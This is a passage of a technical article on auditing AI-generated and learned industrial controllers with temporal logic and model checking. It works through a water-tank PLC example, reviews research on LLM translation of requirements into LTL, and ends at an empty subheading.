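# Auditing learned and AI-generated controller code against specifications

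## Controllers, specifications and finite-state models

A controller is software that reads sensors and commands actuators such as valves, motors and thrusters. The physical process or machine it controls is called the plant. For most of the history of industrial automation, engineers wrote controllers by hand. Now language models generate some controllers, and engineers train others in simulation until they perform well.

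In both cases, someone has to audit the controller before it drives a machine. The audit checks whether the controller meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must never do. Trial runs are part of the audit, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to try. Auditors therefore also use formal verification, which establishes by proof or exhaustive search that no possible run breaks the specification. Real controllers are often too large to search directly, so auditors usually search an extracted model, which is a finite-state machine derived from the code or from the trained controller.

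### The control loop and the scan cycle

A sensor, controller, actuator and plant form a closed loop. In a water tank, the water level sets the voltage of a level sensor, a converter turns the voltage into an integer, the controller computes a command from the integer, and a valve moves, which changes the level and the next reading. The requirements people care about describe this whole loop, for example that the tank never overflows. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) note in *ESBMC-Arduino* that such a requirement enters the software only as a condition on the program variables tied to the sensors and actuators. A check of the software covers only those variables.

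Most industrial controllers run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short routine called the scan cycle for as long as it has power. In each cycle, it copies all inputs into memory, runs the program once from top to bottom, and writes the outputs to the actuators. The inputs stay fixed while the program runs, so the input values and the stored variables together determine everything that one scan does. This makes the PLC convenient to analyse, because its whole behaviour is a single step repeated. However, a signal that appears and vanishes between two reads never reaches the program. Robot programs and learned controllers mostly run in a similar loop, with a fixed time step instead of a scan.

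### Generated code and trained policies

The first kind of object an auditor may receive is program text. PLC programs follow IEC 61131-3, an international standard whose languages include Ladder Diagram (drawn like a relay circuit) and Structured Text (which resembles Pascal). Companies sell AI generators for such code. On 20 April 2026, Siemens began selling the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code and configures devices inside TIA Portal, the company's engineering software (Siemens, 2026). Siemens piloted it with over 100 companies in 19 countries, and a June release added a function that turns a plain-language description of a machine into a complete control project (Siemens, 2026). Another vendor, Software Defined Automation, offers a generator that converts plain-language control logic into IEC 61131-3 code, according to Automation World's *Software Defined Automation Inc.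 Adds AI Capabilities*. The Siemens agent checks its own output against the project's requirements before an engineer sees it. This is probably useful, but a generator that misreads a requirement can repeat the mistake in its own check, so an independent audit can still catch errors that the self-check misses.

A major advantage of generated code is that an auditor can read every threshold and branch in it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

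A trained policy is a function from observations, and sometimes memory, to actions. Engineers usually obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to increase the reward. If the policy is a neural network, the result of training is a long list of numbers. A rule such as "close the valve at 80 percent" may describe what the network does, but no line in that list corresponds to the rule, so nobody can confirm it by reading the numbers.

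Such policies already control real equipment. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned control agents were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* adds that the agents directly control acid gas removal, and that Yokogawa first trained them on a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. An audit at Fadhili can rely on those conventional safety functions to some extent. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first successful in-orbit demonstration of a learned attitude controller, which was trained entirely in simulation and turned the small satellite InnoCube to point in chosen directions. For the satellite, much of the audit concerns whether behaviour learned in a simulator carries over to the real spacecraft.

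### A tank controller

One small program is enough to show most of what an audit involves. A level sensor delivers an integer `adc` between 0 (empty) and 1023 (full scale). The controller converts it to a percentage and sets an alarm and an inlet valve:

```
percent := adc * 100 / 1023;
alarm := percent >= 80;
IF percent >= 80 THEN
    inlet := FALSE;
ELSIF percent <= 60 THEN
    inlet := TRUE;
END_IF;
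```

`TRUE` means the alarm is on or the inlet is open, and both variables start as `FALSE`. The alarm comes from an example by Dantas and colleagues. The inlet is an addition that gives the controller memory, because neither branch runs between 60 and 80 percent and the inlet keeps its previous state. Engineers include such a band to prevent a valve from repeatedly opening and closing when the level hovers around a single threshold.

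The requirement is that whenever `adc` is at least 819, the alarm is on and the inlet closed after that scan.

The number 819 follows from integer division, which drops the fraction. For `adc` = 819 the program computes 81,900 / 1023 = 80.06, which becomes 80, and the alarm comes on. For 818 it computes 81,800 / 1023 = 79.96, which becomes 79, and the alarm stays off. At the lower threshold the same arithmetic gives 60 for a reading of 624 and 61 for 625. The program therefore treats all readings within each of three ranges alike: 0 to 624, 625 to 818, and 819 upwards.

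The requirement refers to the raw reading rather than to `percent`, which the program computes itself. If the requirement used `percent`, a mistake in the scaling formula would affect both the program and the requirement, and a check would pass despite the mistake.

### States, traces and temporal formulas

A state records the values of everything that can affect what happens next, and of anything else the specification mentions. A transition is a possible step from one state to another, which here is one scan. The tank controller's state consists of the last reading, the alarm and the inlet. That makes 1,024 × 2 × 2 = 4,096 combinations, of which 1,218 can occur after a scan.

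Most of those differences are irrelevant to the requirement. What matters about a state is which atomic propositions hold in it, an atomic proposition being a basic statement that is either true or false. Three suffice: *high* (the last reading was at least 819), *alarm* (the alarm is on) and *closed* (the inlet is closed). Snapshots that agree on these three, and that the program treats alike from then on, can share one state. Three states remain:

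| State | Propositions that hold | Next state if `adc` is 0–624 | 625–818 | 819–1023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding (initial) | *closed* | Filling | Holding | Full |
| Filling | none | Filling | Filling | Full |
| Full | *high*, *alarm*, *closed* | Filling | Holding | Full |

A trace represents one run as a sequence of sets, each containing the propositions that hold after a scan. Suppose the readings are 300, 700, 850 and 700. The controller goes from Holding to Filling, stays in Filling, moves to Full and then to Holding, so the trace after the initial state is {}, {}, {*high*, *alarm*, *closed*}, {*closed*}. The valve is closed after the second reading of 700 but not after the first, so a policy with no memory that sees only the current reading could not imitate this program.

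Specifications describe whole traces, and for that purpose they use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Amir Pnueli introduced it as a specification language for programs in 1977. The operators that matter most here are these:

- G *p* ("always *p*"): *p* holds now and after every later scan.
- X *p* ("next *p*"): *p* holds after the next scan.
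- F *p* ("eventually *p*"): *p* holds now or after some later scan.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) uses a box, a circle and a diamond for the same operators. The tank requirement becomes G(*high* → (*alarm* ∧ *closed*)), which means that after every scan, if the reading was high, the alarm is on and the inlet is closed. The formula doesn't need X because each state records the reading together with the outputs the program computed from it in the same scan.

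This formula is a safety property, usually glossed as "nothing bad ever happens". More exactly, every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Here, one scan with a high reading and an open inlet violates the formula, whatever comes later. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite run can refute it. An example is G(*alarm* → F ¬*alarm*), which requires every alarm to end eventually. However long the alarm has been on, it might still turn off, so only an endless run can violate this property. The table allows such a run, since the controller stays in Full for as long as the readings stay high. Whether they can stay high forever depends on the plant, including whether anything draws water from the tank, so it can't be determined from the controller's code alone.

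### Model checking, and what tests leave open

Model checking is the exhaustive search of a model's states for a violation of a specification. For the tank requirement, the search starts in the initial state, Holding, where *high* is false and the formula holds. One transition from there can reach Filling and Full. The formula also holds in Filling, where *high* is false, and in Full, where all three propositions are true. All nine entries in the table lead to these three states, so the search ends, and no run of the model, of any length, violates the requirement. Liveness properties need a more elaborate search because the checker has to look for endless loops. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the general idea as collecting all traces that the model can produce and all traces that violate the formula, then testing whether the two sets overlap.

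Suppose the generator mistakenly wrote `percent > 80` in the line that closes the inlet but got the alarm line right. Readings from 819 to 828 give exactly 80, so the alarm comes on but the inlet keeps its earlier state. The model now has a fourth state, in which *high* and *alarm* hold and *closed* does not. The checker can reach it in two scans, for example with a reading of 300, which opens the inlet, and then 819. It returns this run as a counterexample, a trace that violates the specification, which an engineer can replay on the program.

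Testing could easily miss this fault. The inlet starts closed, so a test that powers up the controller, feeds it one reading and checks the outputs will pass for all 1,024 possible readings. Of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of readings, 6,250 (about 0.6 percent) expose the fault, so a hundred random pairs would miss it more often than not. A slow ramp from empty to full exposes it at once, but somebody has to think of trying that, and the equivalent test is much less obvious for a program with forty inputs and a dozen timers.

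The same thing happens in larger systems. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe Alice, a driverless vehicle from the California Institute of Technology, whose driving software handled emergency-stop commands with a five-state machine. Model checking showed that an early version did not always change state when a command arrived. The software sampled the current command only at the start of each iteration, so it could miss a "pause" followed immediately by a "run", and the vehicle would not stop. The engineers changed the software to queue the commands and process them one by one. A road test would have revealed the problem only if the two commands had arrived within a fraction of a second.

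The number of states an exhaustive search must cover grows quickly as components and variables are added. Two independent tank controllers of this kind have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, ten have 59,049, and a single 16-bit counter can multiply the number of states by 65,536. This growth, called state explosion, is the main reason for checking a small extracted model instead of the full program.

### From intent to device

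A successful check shows that a model satisfies a formula. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues state explicitly that such guarantees apply to the model and not the actual system. The result applies to a real tank only if each item in this chain matches the next: what people intend, the specification, the model, the code, and the device.

A specification can fail to capture what its writers intended. A program that keeps the alarm on and the inlet closed forever satisfies the tank requirement but is useless, because nobody wrote down that the tank should ever fill. Language models can draft formal specifications from plain text, but the drafts need review. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language-model translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. That benchmark concerns the plans of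 AI agents, so the figures do not transfer directly to controllers, but there is no obvious reason to expect controller requirements to be easy to translate.

Atomic propositions connect the specification to the model. If *closed* means that the valve has been commanded to close, the check does not cover a valve that has jammed open. The model may also differ from the code, either by including behaviours that the code cannot produce (an over-approximation) or by omitting some that it can (an under-approximation). For a trained policy, the model must match a network instead of code, and this is harder to establish because there is no program text from which to derive the model.

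The last link is between the code and the device. Dantas and colleagues explain that on OpenPLC, a widely used open-source platform, one compiler translates the PLC program into C, a second translates the C for the particular board, and a runtime library connects the variables to physical pins. Each step can change what the program does. Even if the translation is perfect, the program still uses the board's integers, which may be too small to hold a product like `adc * 100`.

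## Stating what the controller must do

An audit starts with a list of the items it covers. For the tank controller, these are the source file and its version, the two compilers between the source and the board, the board itself, and the wiring of the level sensor and the valve. For a trained policy, the file of weights replaces the source file, and the list also includes the code that scales the sensor readings before they reach the network. The wiring belongs on the list because the specification depends on it. `inlet = FALSE` removes power from the valve, and whether the water then stops depends on the type of valve. If someone installed a valve that opens when unpowered, the room could flood even if the program satisfied every formula.

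Next, the auditor collects requirements from the process description, the alarm list, the operating manual and the people who run the plant. Some of these concern things that the controller doesn't represent, so checking the controller can't show whether they are met. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model splits an informal description into single requirements, removes those that cannot be checked against the system model, and translates the rest into queries for a model checker. It reports that the filtering was reliable in three scenarios. An auditor should keep the removed requirements on the list, because they still need to be checked another way. The list also needs requirements that seemed too obvious to write down. For example, the tank's inlet must open when the reading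 is 624 or less, which rules out the program that keeps the inlet closed forever.

### Tying words to variables

Each atomic proposition needs a definition that refers to something in the controller:

| Proposition | Definition | Value taken from |
|---|---|---|
| *high* | `adc >= 819` | the input read in this scan |
| *alarm* | `alarm = TRUE` | the end of the scan |
| *closed* | `inlet = FALSE` | the end of the scan |

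A trained policy has no variable named `inlet`, so the definition has to specify a position in the network's output and a threshold, such as "second output below 0.5".

Matching propositions by how similar their names look is risky. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) describes AutoSafeLTL, in which a language model turns driving instructions into formulas and a checker compares them with fixed safety rules. Another language model replaces propositions in the formula with similar ones from the rules. In the paper's worked example, it correctly changed `go_straight_500m` to `straight_500m` but left `right_turn_Maple_St` unchanged, although the rule uses `right_turn`. The checker treats these as unrelated names, so a rule about right turns doesn't apply to the turn into Maple Street.

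*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) binds propositions to named calls instead. Its system concerns software agents, in which a language model writes a plan that calls tools, but the technique carries over to machine controllers. The proposition `call_isolate_host` is true at the step where the plan cuts a computer off from the network. Some tools also have a history proposition, such as `request_ir_approval_called`, which stays true once the plan has requested approval. The rule "approval before isolation" needs the history proposition because the two calls never happen in the same step. A PLC program has the same distinction between "the operator is pressing the acknowledge button" and "the operator has acknowledged the alarm".

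### What "when" means

Suppose the process description contains the sentence "When the level is at 80 percent or more, the inlet is closed." The propositions are *high* and *closed*, but "when" has at least two plausible readings. If the inlet must be closed in the same scan, the formula is G(*high* → *closed*). If it must be closed in the next scan, the formula is G(*high* → X *closed*).

The tank program satisfies the same-scan formula but violates the next-scan formula. A reading of 850 closes the inlet, and if the next reading is 300, the program reopens it just one scan after the high reading. This is the right behavior for the tank, but a checker would return it as a counterexample.

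Now suppose the line that computes `percent` moves to the end of the program, so that each scan acts on the previous reading. If the first reading is 850, `percent` is still 0 when the program decides, and the inlet opens while the level is high. The verdicts are now reversed:

| Formula | Original program | `percent` computed last |
|---|---|---|
| G(*high* → *closed*) | holds | fails |
| G(*high* → X *closed*) | fails | holds |

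If a scan takes ten milliseconds, the delay probably doesn't matter to the tank, and a plant engineer may accept both programs. The appropriate formula is then G(*high* → (*closed* ∨ X *closed*)), which both programs satisfy. Choosing among the three formulas requires knowing how fast the tank fills, which isn't in the sentence.

Even shorter phrases are ambiguous. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) note in *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* that "signal READY holds" could mean that READY is true now, at the next step (X READY) or from now on (G READY), or that it keeps its present value for one more step. NASA's tool FRET deals with this by requiring engineers to write requirements in a restricted English where each phrase has one fixed meaning. Before any analysis starts, they must therefore decide details such as whether something has to happen instantly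 or within a time limit.

### Assumptions about the plant

Some requirements hold only if the plant cooperates. One is the previous section's G(*alarm* → F ¬*alarm*), which fails if the level stays high forever. With an explicit assumption, the requirement becomes

G(*closed* → F ¬*high*) → G(*alarm* → F ¬*alarm*).

The part before the middle arrow is the assumption that whenever the inlet is closed, the level eventually drops below the threshold, for example because someone draws water. The tank program satisfies the whole formula. Someone who knows the plant has to judge whether the assumption is true, and it may be false if nobody draws water at weekends.

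Language models are unlikely to supply these assumptions unprompted, and translation instructions sometimes forbid them to. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates English into temporal logic and then constructs a controller for a small vehicle from the formula. The system's prompt tells the model not to introduce assumptions about the domain. This is sensible because an invented assumption could weaken the requirement without anyone noticing, but it means a person has to write the assumptions down. In the vehicle example, one such assumption is that the blue and green regions of the map do not overlap, so the vehicle can never be in both at once.

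### Passing for the wrong reason

A formula of the form "always, if *p* then *q*" passes vacuously in any run where *p* never occurs. Suppose an auditor copies the definition of *high* from another project, whose converter outputs readings up to 4095. That definition is `adc >= 3276`, which is 80 percent of the maximum. The tank's converter never outputs more than 1023, so *high* never occurs, and the requirement holds for every program, including one that never closes the inlet.

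Assumptions can have the same effect. If someone reasons that the controller keeps the level below 80 percent and therefore assumes G ¬*high*, the checker ignores all the runs that the requirement is about. Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, describe a related case in which a formula that no trace can satisfy implies every other formula, because no trace can be a counterexample. They discard such drafts before comparing formulas.

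An easy precaution is to run the checker on G ¬*high* with all assumptions in place. The proof should fail, with a counterexample in which a high reading occurs. If it succeeds, no high reading can occur in the model, and the original requirement holds only vacuously.

This doesn't detect errors in the second half of the formula. If the definition of *closed* refers to a leftover variable that is always `FALSE`, high readings do occur and the formula still passes. To expose this, the auditor plants a known fault by changing the closing condition to `percent > 80`, the mistake from the previous section, and runs the check again. The check fails if the definitions are correct but passes if *closed* refers to the leftover variable. Nikolaou and colleagues used a similar test on 20 requirements, each with one correct plan and one violating plan. Their formulas accepted every correct plan and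 rejected every violating one. However, the researchers wrote the faulty plans to match the requirements, so the result gives little evidence of how well the formulas catch faults that nobody anticipated.

Finally, a second person should read example traces. For the "when" question, the auditor could show a plant engineer a run in which the reading is 850 with the inlet closed, then 300 with the inlet open. If the engineer accepts this run, they have shown that the next-scan formula is wrong without reading any logic. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, built on this idea with ARTEMIS, a tool that uses each accepted or rejected trace to eliminate some of the candidate formulas. On five sets of real safety-critical requirements, they report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of existing tools and up to 10.83 times less manual validation effort.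 Language models might also help write the examples. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM generated Test Cases* (2026) evaluates this for simple data models.

### How well language models write formulas

Bayat and colleagues tested how well language models translate English into formulas, using 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. They generated random formulas, kept 897 distinct ones that were satisfiable and non-trivial, and added 578 rewritten versions. Fixed rules turned each formula into English, and three language models paraphrased the result. A translation counted as correct only if exactly the same traces satisfied both it and the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69.0 percent right, GPT-5.5 66.8 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46.7 percent.

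Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, while sentence length mattered much less. I expect typical controller requirements to be easier than this benchmark, because the random formulas have up to 80 symbols and nine levels of nested temporal operators, while the tank requirement has six symbols and one level. However, when the researchers reworded the sentences as instructions for the vehicle, Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48.4 percent right.

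Some of the errors came from the English paraphrases. The researchers reviewed only the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3 percent of all paraphrases, which raised average scores by about ten percentage points. Because reviewing only these failures could raise scores but not lower them, the final figures may be somewhat too high.

Bayat and Jungers measured how translation errors affect controllers. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro on 826 test specifications for the same kind of vehicle, and a program constructed controllers from the generated formulas. With a single query per requirement, they obtained a controller in 88.5 percent of cases. In 34.5 percent of all cases, they obtained a controller from a formula that was not equivalent to the intended one. Equivalence is stricter than necessary, because a controller that satisfies a stronger formula also satisfies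 the intended one. In 22.7 percent of all cases, they obtained a controller from a formula that did not imply the intended one.

To reduce this risk, the method queries the model ten times, groups answers with the same meaning, and requires the controller to satisfy the *k* most common meanings at once. It uses 300 specifications with known correct formulas to find the smallest *k* for which (*L* + 1) / 301 is at most the chosen risk limit, where *L* is the sum of the error rates on those specifications at that *k*. With a limit of 15 percent, the method combined three meanings, issued controllers for 84.6 percent of requirements, and had a measured risk of 13.5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, it issued no controllers.

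The 13.5 percent is a share of all requirements, and as a share of the controllers issued it is about 16 percent. Combining every meaning found in the ten answers still gave a result that was too weak or contradictory for about 18 percent of requirements. Repeated queries don't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time. The guarantee requires that new requirements resemble the 300 known ones, and an auditor at a new plant is unlikely to have 300 solved examples.

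The older study by Mendoza and colleagues used longer specifications, with descriptions of 268 to 643 words for three modules of the Arm AMBA AHB bus, a protocol that parts of a chip use to exchange data. Their tool SynthTL uses GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to split the text into small phrases and write a formula for each. A person accepts or corrects the pieces, and ordinary code assembles them. All six runs ended with a correct formula. The reviewer inspected 81 to 117 pieces per run, which averaged about 2.4 percent of the length of the full formula, and had to correct 37.5 percent of the piece formulas in the final result. An earlier tool, nl2spec, uses a language model to assemble the pieces, and it failed in all six runs even though the researchers gave it correct pieces. The researchers already had a correct formalisation to compare against, so the review will probably be harder for an auditor.

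Nikolaou and colleagues also leave the final formula to ordinary code. Their language model fills in one of ten typed forms, such as "*b* only after *a*", and code rejects unknown names and writes the formula. They compared this pipeline with direct generation on 97 agent tasks:

| Method | Valid formulas | Tasks without a faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 182 of 655 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 574 of 612 | 79 |
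| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 493 of 494 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 551 of 554 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed pipeline | 182 of 182 | 97 |

The pipeline would matter a lot for a weak model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 made only one error without it. Haiku also wrote far fewer formulas with the pipeline, and the comparison doesn't show whether the missing ones would have been useful. More importantly, "valid" means only that a formula's syntax is correct and every name in it exists. In one example, a user asks an agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The pipeline's formula requires that changing the password is still possible after the check, so a plan that changes the password every time satisfies it.

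### Consistency with rules and agreement with intent

AutoSafeLTL's results show that a formula can pass a formal check and still differ from what people want. Li and colleagues tested the system on 50 traffic tasks generated by GPT. Of the initial formulas, 98 percent violated the safety rule. The system revised the formulas and withheld any that still failed, so none of its outputs violated the rule. It produced an output for 36 of the 50 tasks, and the researchers put the agreement between these outputs and the original instructions at 88 percent. Some of the differences arose because the system had added or changed steps to satisfy the rule.

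The rule itself also needs checking. In the researchers' description, it requires the car to go straight or turn right first, and then to turn left and go straight to the destination. The formula they print is different:

```
G((straight_500m ∨ right_turn) → (right_turn → straight_500m → left_turn))
    → G(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination)
```

Under the usual reading of chained arrows, the condition on the first line fails only if, in some single step, the car turns right and goes straight for 500 metres without turning left. An ordinary trip has no such step, so the second line applies and requires the car to have arrived at every step, including the first. Ordinary trips therefore violate the rule. This may partly explain why nearly all of the initial formulas failed. Reading one example trace of a normal trip would have revealed the problem.

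### Who should write the specification

If the same model writes the code and the specification, one misreading can affect both. Suppose a generator takes "at 80 percent or more" to mean "above 80 percent". Its program closes the inlet only when `percent > 80`, and its specification defines *high* as `adc >= 829`, the lowest reading that gives 81. The faulty program passes the check, and neither precaution reveals the error, because the definition isn't vacuous and a cruder planted fault would still make the check fail. A second author who works from the English sentence and hasn't seen the code is more likely to write the correct threshold, 819.

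Some evidence suggests that this is a practical concern. In *Spec2Control* (2025), a language model generated control logic from plant descriptions, and in 5 of 173 cases it invented an alarm value or missed one that the description specified. Checking the logic against a specification taken from the description would expose such an error, but a specification taken from the logic itself would repeat it. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that requirements written by language models stay closer to implementation details than traditional ones.

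Letting the code help choose between readings can also reduce independence, though less obviously. After a reviewer accepts several readings of a phrase as reasonable, SynthTL searches for a combination that holds on the design. If a reviewer accepted both readings of "when" for the tank, this search would find one formula that the original program satisfies and another that the delayed program satisfies, so both programs would pass. In an audit, someone should therefore choose the reading before running the check.

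I think it's best for a model to draft formulas from the English alone and for a person to confirm them. Drafts take little effort to produce, and the differences between them give the auditor specific questions to ask the plant engineer. In a preliminary test by Bayat and Jungers, ten answers to the same sentence had 2.28 different meanings on average. The engineer can answer the auditor's questions by judging traces or by reading the formula in plain English. Bayat and colleagues produce that English with fixed rules, so a language model can't hide an error in the formula. They haven't yet measured how confirmation by users affects the resulting controllers, so it's unclear how many errors people would catch.

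The auditor should also keep every version of the formula with its definitions and assumptions. If a formula changes after a failed check, either by hand or in an automatic repair loop, a later reader needs to know whether the change corrected a mistake or weakened the requirement enough for the program to pass.

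## Extracting a finite-state model from program code

The three-state table for the tank controller came from reading seven lines of code and working out by hand which readings the program treats alike. For a program with forty inputs, that is too slow and error-prone, so auditors need another way to get the model. There are three main options:

- **Rule-based translation** replaces each construct of the programming language, such as an `if` or a function call, with a small fixed automaton and joins the pieces. It suits short robot programs whose requirements concern the order of calls.
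- **Scan-cycle translation** turns one whole scan of a PLC program into one step of the model, including the arithmetic. It is usually the best choice for an industrial controller if a translator for its language exists.
- **A language model** can read the code and write the model. This is an option for code that no translator supports, but a pass on such a model means little until someone has compared the model with the code.

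The main ideas are more than twenty years old. Around 2000, Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith at Bell Labs built FeaVer to check the call-processing software of the PathStar access server, a telephone switch. Its extractor, which became the tool Modex, kept the control flow of the C code and used a table to determine whether to keep, simplify or hide each statement. When the code changed, engineers could reuse the table instead of rebuilding the model by hand. Bandera, which James Corbett, Matthew Dwyer, John Hatcliff and colleagues presented in 2000, extracted models from Java. It removed statements that could not affect the property being checked and replaced large data types with small ones, for example reducing an integer to negative, zero or positive.

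### Rule-based translation of robot programs

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, apply fixed rules to robot programs written by a language model. The programs call two kinds of functions. Sensing functions such as `pedestrian_observed()` return true or false, and action functions such as `stop()` and `velocity_publisher()` make the robot do something. A designer assigns an atomic proposition to each function. The algorithm, Exe2FSA, then works as follows:

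1. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which each keyword or call is a node and the parts nested inside it hang below.
2. The algorithm walks through the tree. When it reaches a keyword with only simple parts below it, it looks up a built-in rule and gets a small automaton. An `if` becomes a state with two outgoing transitions, one for each value of the condition, and a `while` also has a transition that leads back. For more deeply nested parts, the algorithm calls itself.
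3. It joins the small automata in program order, with transitions that the program can always take.
4. It combines the result with a model of the environment.

In step 3, the printed algorithm attaches each statement to the first state of the statement before it. This works after a single call, which needs only one state, but after an `if` the next statement should follow the end of whichever branch ran. Anyone who implements the algorithm from the paper has to correct this.

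The environment model has one state for each combination of sensing propositions, so *n* propositions give 2ⁿ states, and it allows a transition from every state to every other. A pedestrian can therefore appear or vanish at any step. These transitions cover every way real pedestrians could behave and many ways they couldn't.

Each state of the combined model, called the product, pairs a program state with an environment state. At each step, the current environment state determines which transition the program takes, and the environment can move to any state. A proposition holds in a pair exactly when it holds in the program state or the environment state.

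Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs that make a small wheeled robot turn right at an intersection. The requirement was G(*pedestrian* → X ¬*publish velocity*), meaning that if there is a pedestrian now, the program doesn't send a velocity command in the next step. One of the two programs they show failed because it did not look again after stopping. A simplified program with the same fault is:

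```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

The rules turn it into this automaton:

| State | Proposition that holds | Next state if *pedestrian* | Next state if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Stop | Move |
| Stop | *stop* | Move | Move |
| Move | *publish velocity* | Done | Done |
| Done | none | Done | Done |

The environment has two states, with and without a pedestrian, so the product has eight. The checker finds a violation in two steps. A pedestrian is present at Start, so the program goes to Stop. A pedestrian is also present at Stop, but the program goes to Move. When Yang and colleagues ran the failing program on the robot, it drove while a pedestrian was present.

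Replacing `if` with `while` changes one entry in the table, so that Stop leads back to Stop as long as a pedestrian is present. The program can reach Move only from a step without a pedestrian, so the requirement holds.

Even so, a robot running the repaired program could hit someone. Move takes a single step in the model, while a real turn takes seconds. If a pedestrian steps out during the turn, the model is already in Move or Done and no further velocity command follows. The formula still holds because it restricts only when the program sends commands, not when the robot moves. To check the robot's motion, an auditor needs a model with separate "turn started" and "turn finished" events, and a program that keeps checking for pedestrians between them.

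The verdict can also depend on which program statements count as steps. Suppose the repaired program logs a message after the loop and then drives. If the extractor gives the log call its own state, a pedestrian can appear in that state just before Move, and the program fails. If the extractor omits the log call because it has no proposition, the program passes. Since X refers to the model's next state, the auditor has to decide what counts as a step before using X in a specification.

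A similar problem arises in another example from the same paper, in which a robot has to fetch a backpack from a lounge and may ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are there: G(¬(*person* ∧ *backpack*) → ¬*ask*). One program failed because the first person could answer "no" and take the backpack away, and the robot would then ask the next person without checking that the backpack was still there, a case few people would think to test. A second program passed. However, if the environment can change at every step, the backpack can also disappear between the check and the question, and every program that ever asks would fail. The passing model must therefore keep the values seen at the check until the step in which the robot asks. This is reasonable if the check and the question happen within milliseconds of each other, but the audit record should include this timing assumption.

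#### Dropped assignments and missing rules

The automata that Yang and colleagues show leave out variable assignments, which they consider irrelevant to the specification. This is often true, but consider a program that stores what it saw:

```
clear = not pedestrian_observed()
wait_for_green_light()
if clear:
    velocity_publisher()
```

If the extractor drops the assignment and treats `clear` as "no pedestrian now", the model checks for pedestrians after the light changes. The real program checked before the change, perhaps a minute earlier, so the model passes verification even though the program is dangerous.

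A safer rule lets any condition that depends on a dropped variable be either true or false. The model of this program would then include a run in which a pedestrian is present and `clear` is true, and the check would fail. The same rule turns a loop that repeats three times into one that can repeat any number of times. The rule may cause false alarms, but it doesn't hide violations of safety properties.

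Exe2FSA also has no rule for constructs outside its built-in list. Depending on the implementation, these might include exceptions, or callbacks that run whenever a sensor message arrives. A callback that sends velocity commands could violate the requirement at any moment, so an extractor that skips it produces a model that doesn't match the program.

Such translation errors can spread if people use the verdicts for other purposes. Yang and colleagues prove when verified programs can be combined safely, and they also fine-tune the language model on programs that pass verification. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of translation to label training data for a learned checker. It treats the model checker's verdict as the ground truth, so a translation error becomes a wrong label.

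### Translating the scan cycle

The tank requirement depends on integer arithmetic, so a translation that drops assignments cannot be used to check it. A PLC runs one short routine repeatedly and holds its inputs fixed during each run, so a translator can keep all the arithmetic and treat each run as a single step.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC*, describe a translator that does this for ladder diagrams. It produces an endless loop. Each pass gives every input an arbitrary new value, runs the program's rungs in order, saves the values needed to detect changes in the next scan, and checks the requirements. The tank program is in Structured Text, but the same approach works for it:

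```
alarm := FALSE;  inlet := FALSE;
LOOP
    adc := any value from 0 to 1023;
    percent := adc * 100 / 1023;
    alarm := percent >= 80;
    IF percent >= 80 THEN
        inlet := FALSE;
    ELSIF percent <= 60 THEN
        inlet := TRUE;
    END_IF;
    CHECK adc < 819 OR (alarm AND NOT inlet);
END_LOOP
```

The last line of the loop is the requirement G(*high* → (*alarm* ∧ *closed*)), written with the program's variables. It comes after the program has finished the scan's work, so it does not check the variables' intermediate values.

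The translator has to decide which variables get new values and which remember old ones:

| Variable | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `adc` | new value in every scan | the program reads it but never writes it |
| `percent` | computed in every scan | the program overwrites it before reading it |
| `alarm` | computed in every scan | needed in the state only because the requirement mentions it |
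| `inlet` | kept from scan to scan | neither branch changes it between 61 and 79 percent |

A scan can end in 1,218 combinations. The initial state is not one of them, because it has a reading of 0 and a closed inlet, and a scan with that reading leaves the inlet open. The model therefore has 1,219 states. Each has 1,024 successors, one for each possible next reading, for a total of about 1.25 million transitions.

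A checker can search that easily, but grouping the readings makes the model readable. If `adc` has three values, one for each of the ranges 0–624, 625–818 and 819–1023, five states remain. Two of them have the inlet open and the alarm off and behave identically from then on, so they merge into Filling. The initial state likewise merges with the closed state in the middle range, giving Holding. The result is the three-state table from the start. ESBMC, the checker behind ESBMC-PLC, doesn't need this grouping because it expresses the scan as a logical formula over bits and gives it to a solver, which can handle many readings at once.

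#### Inputs and number ranges

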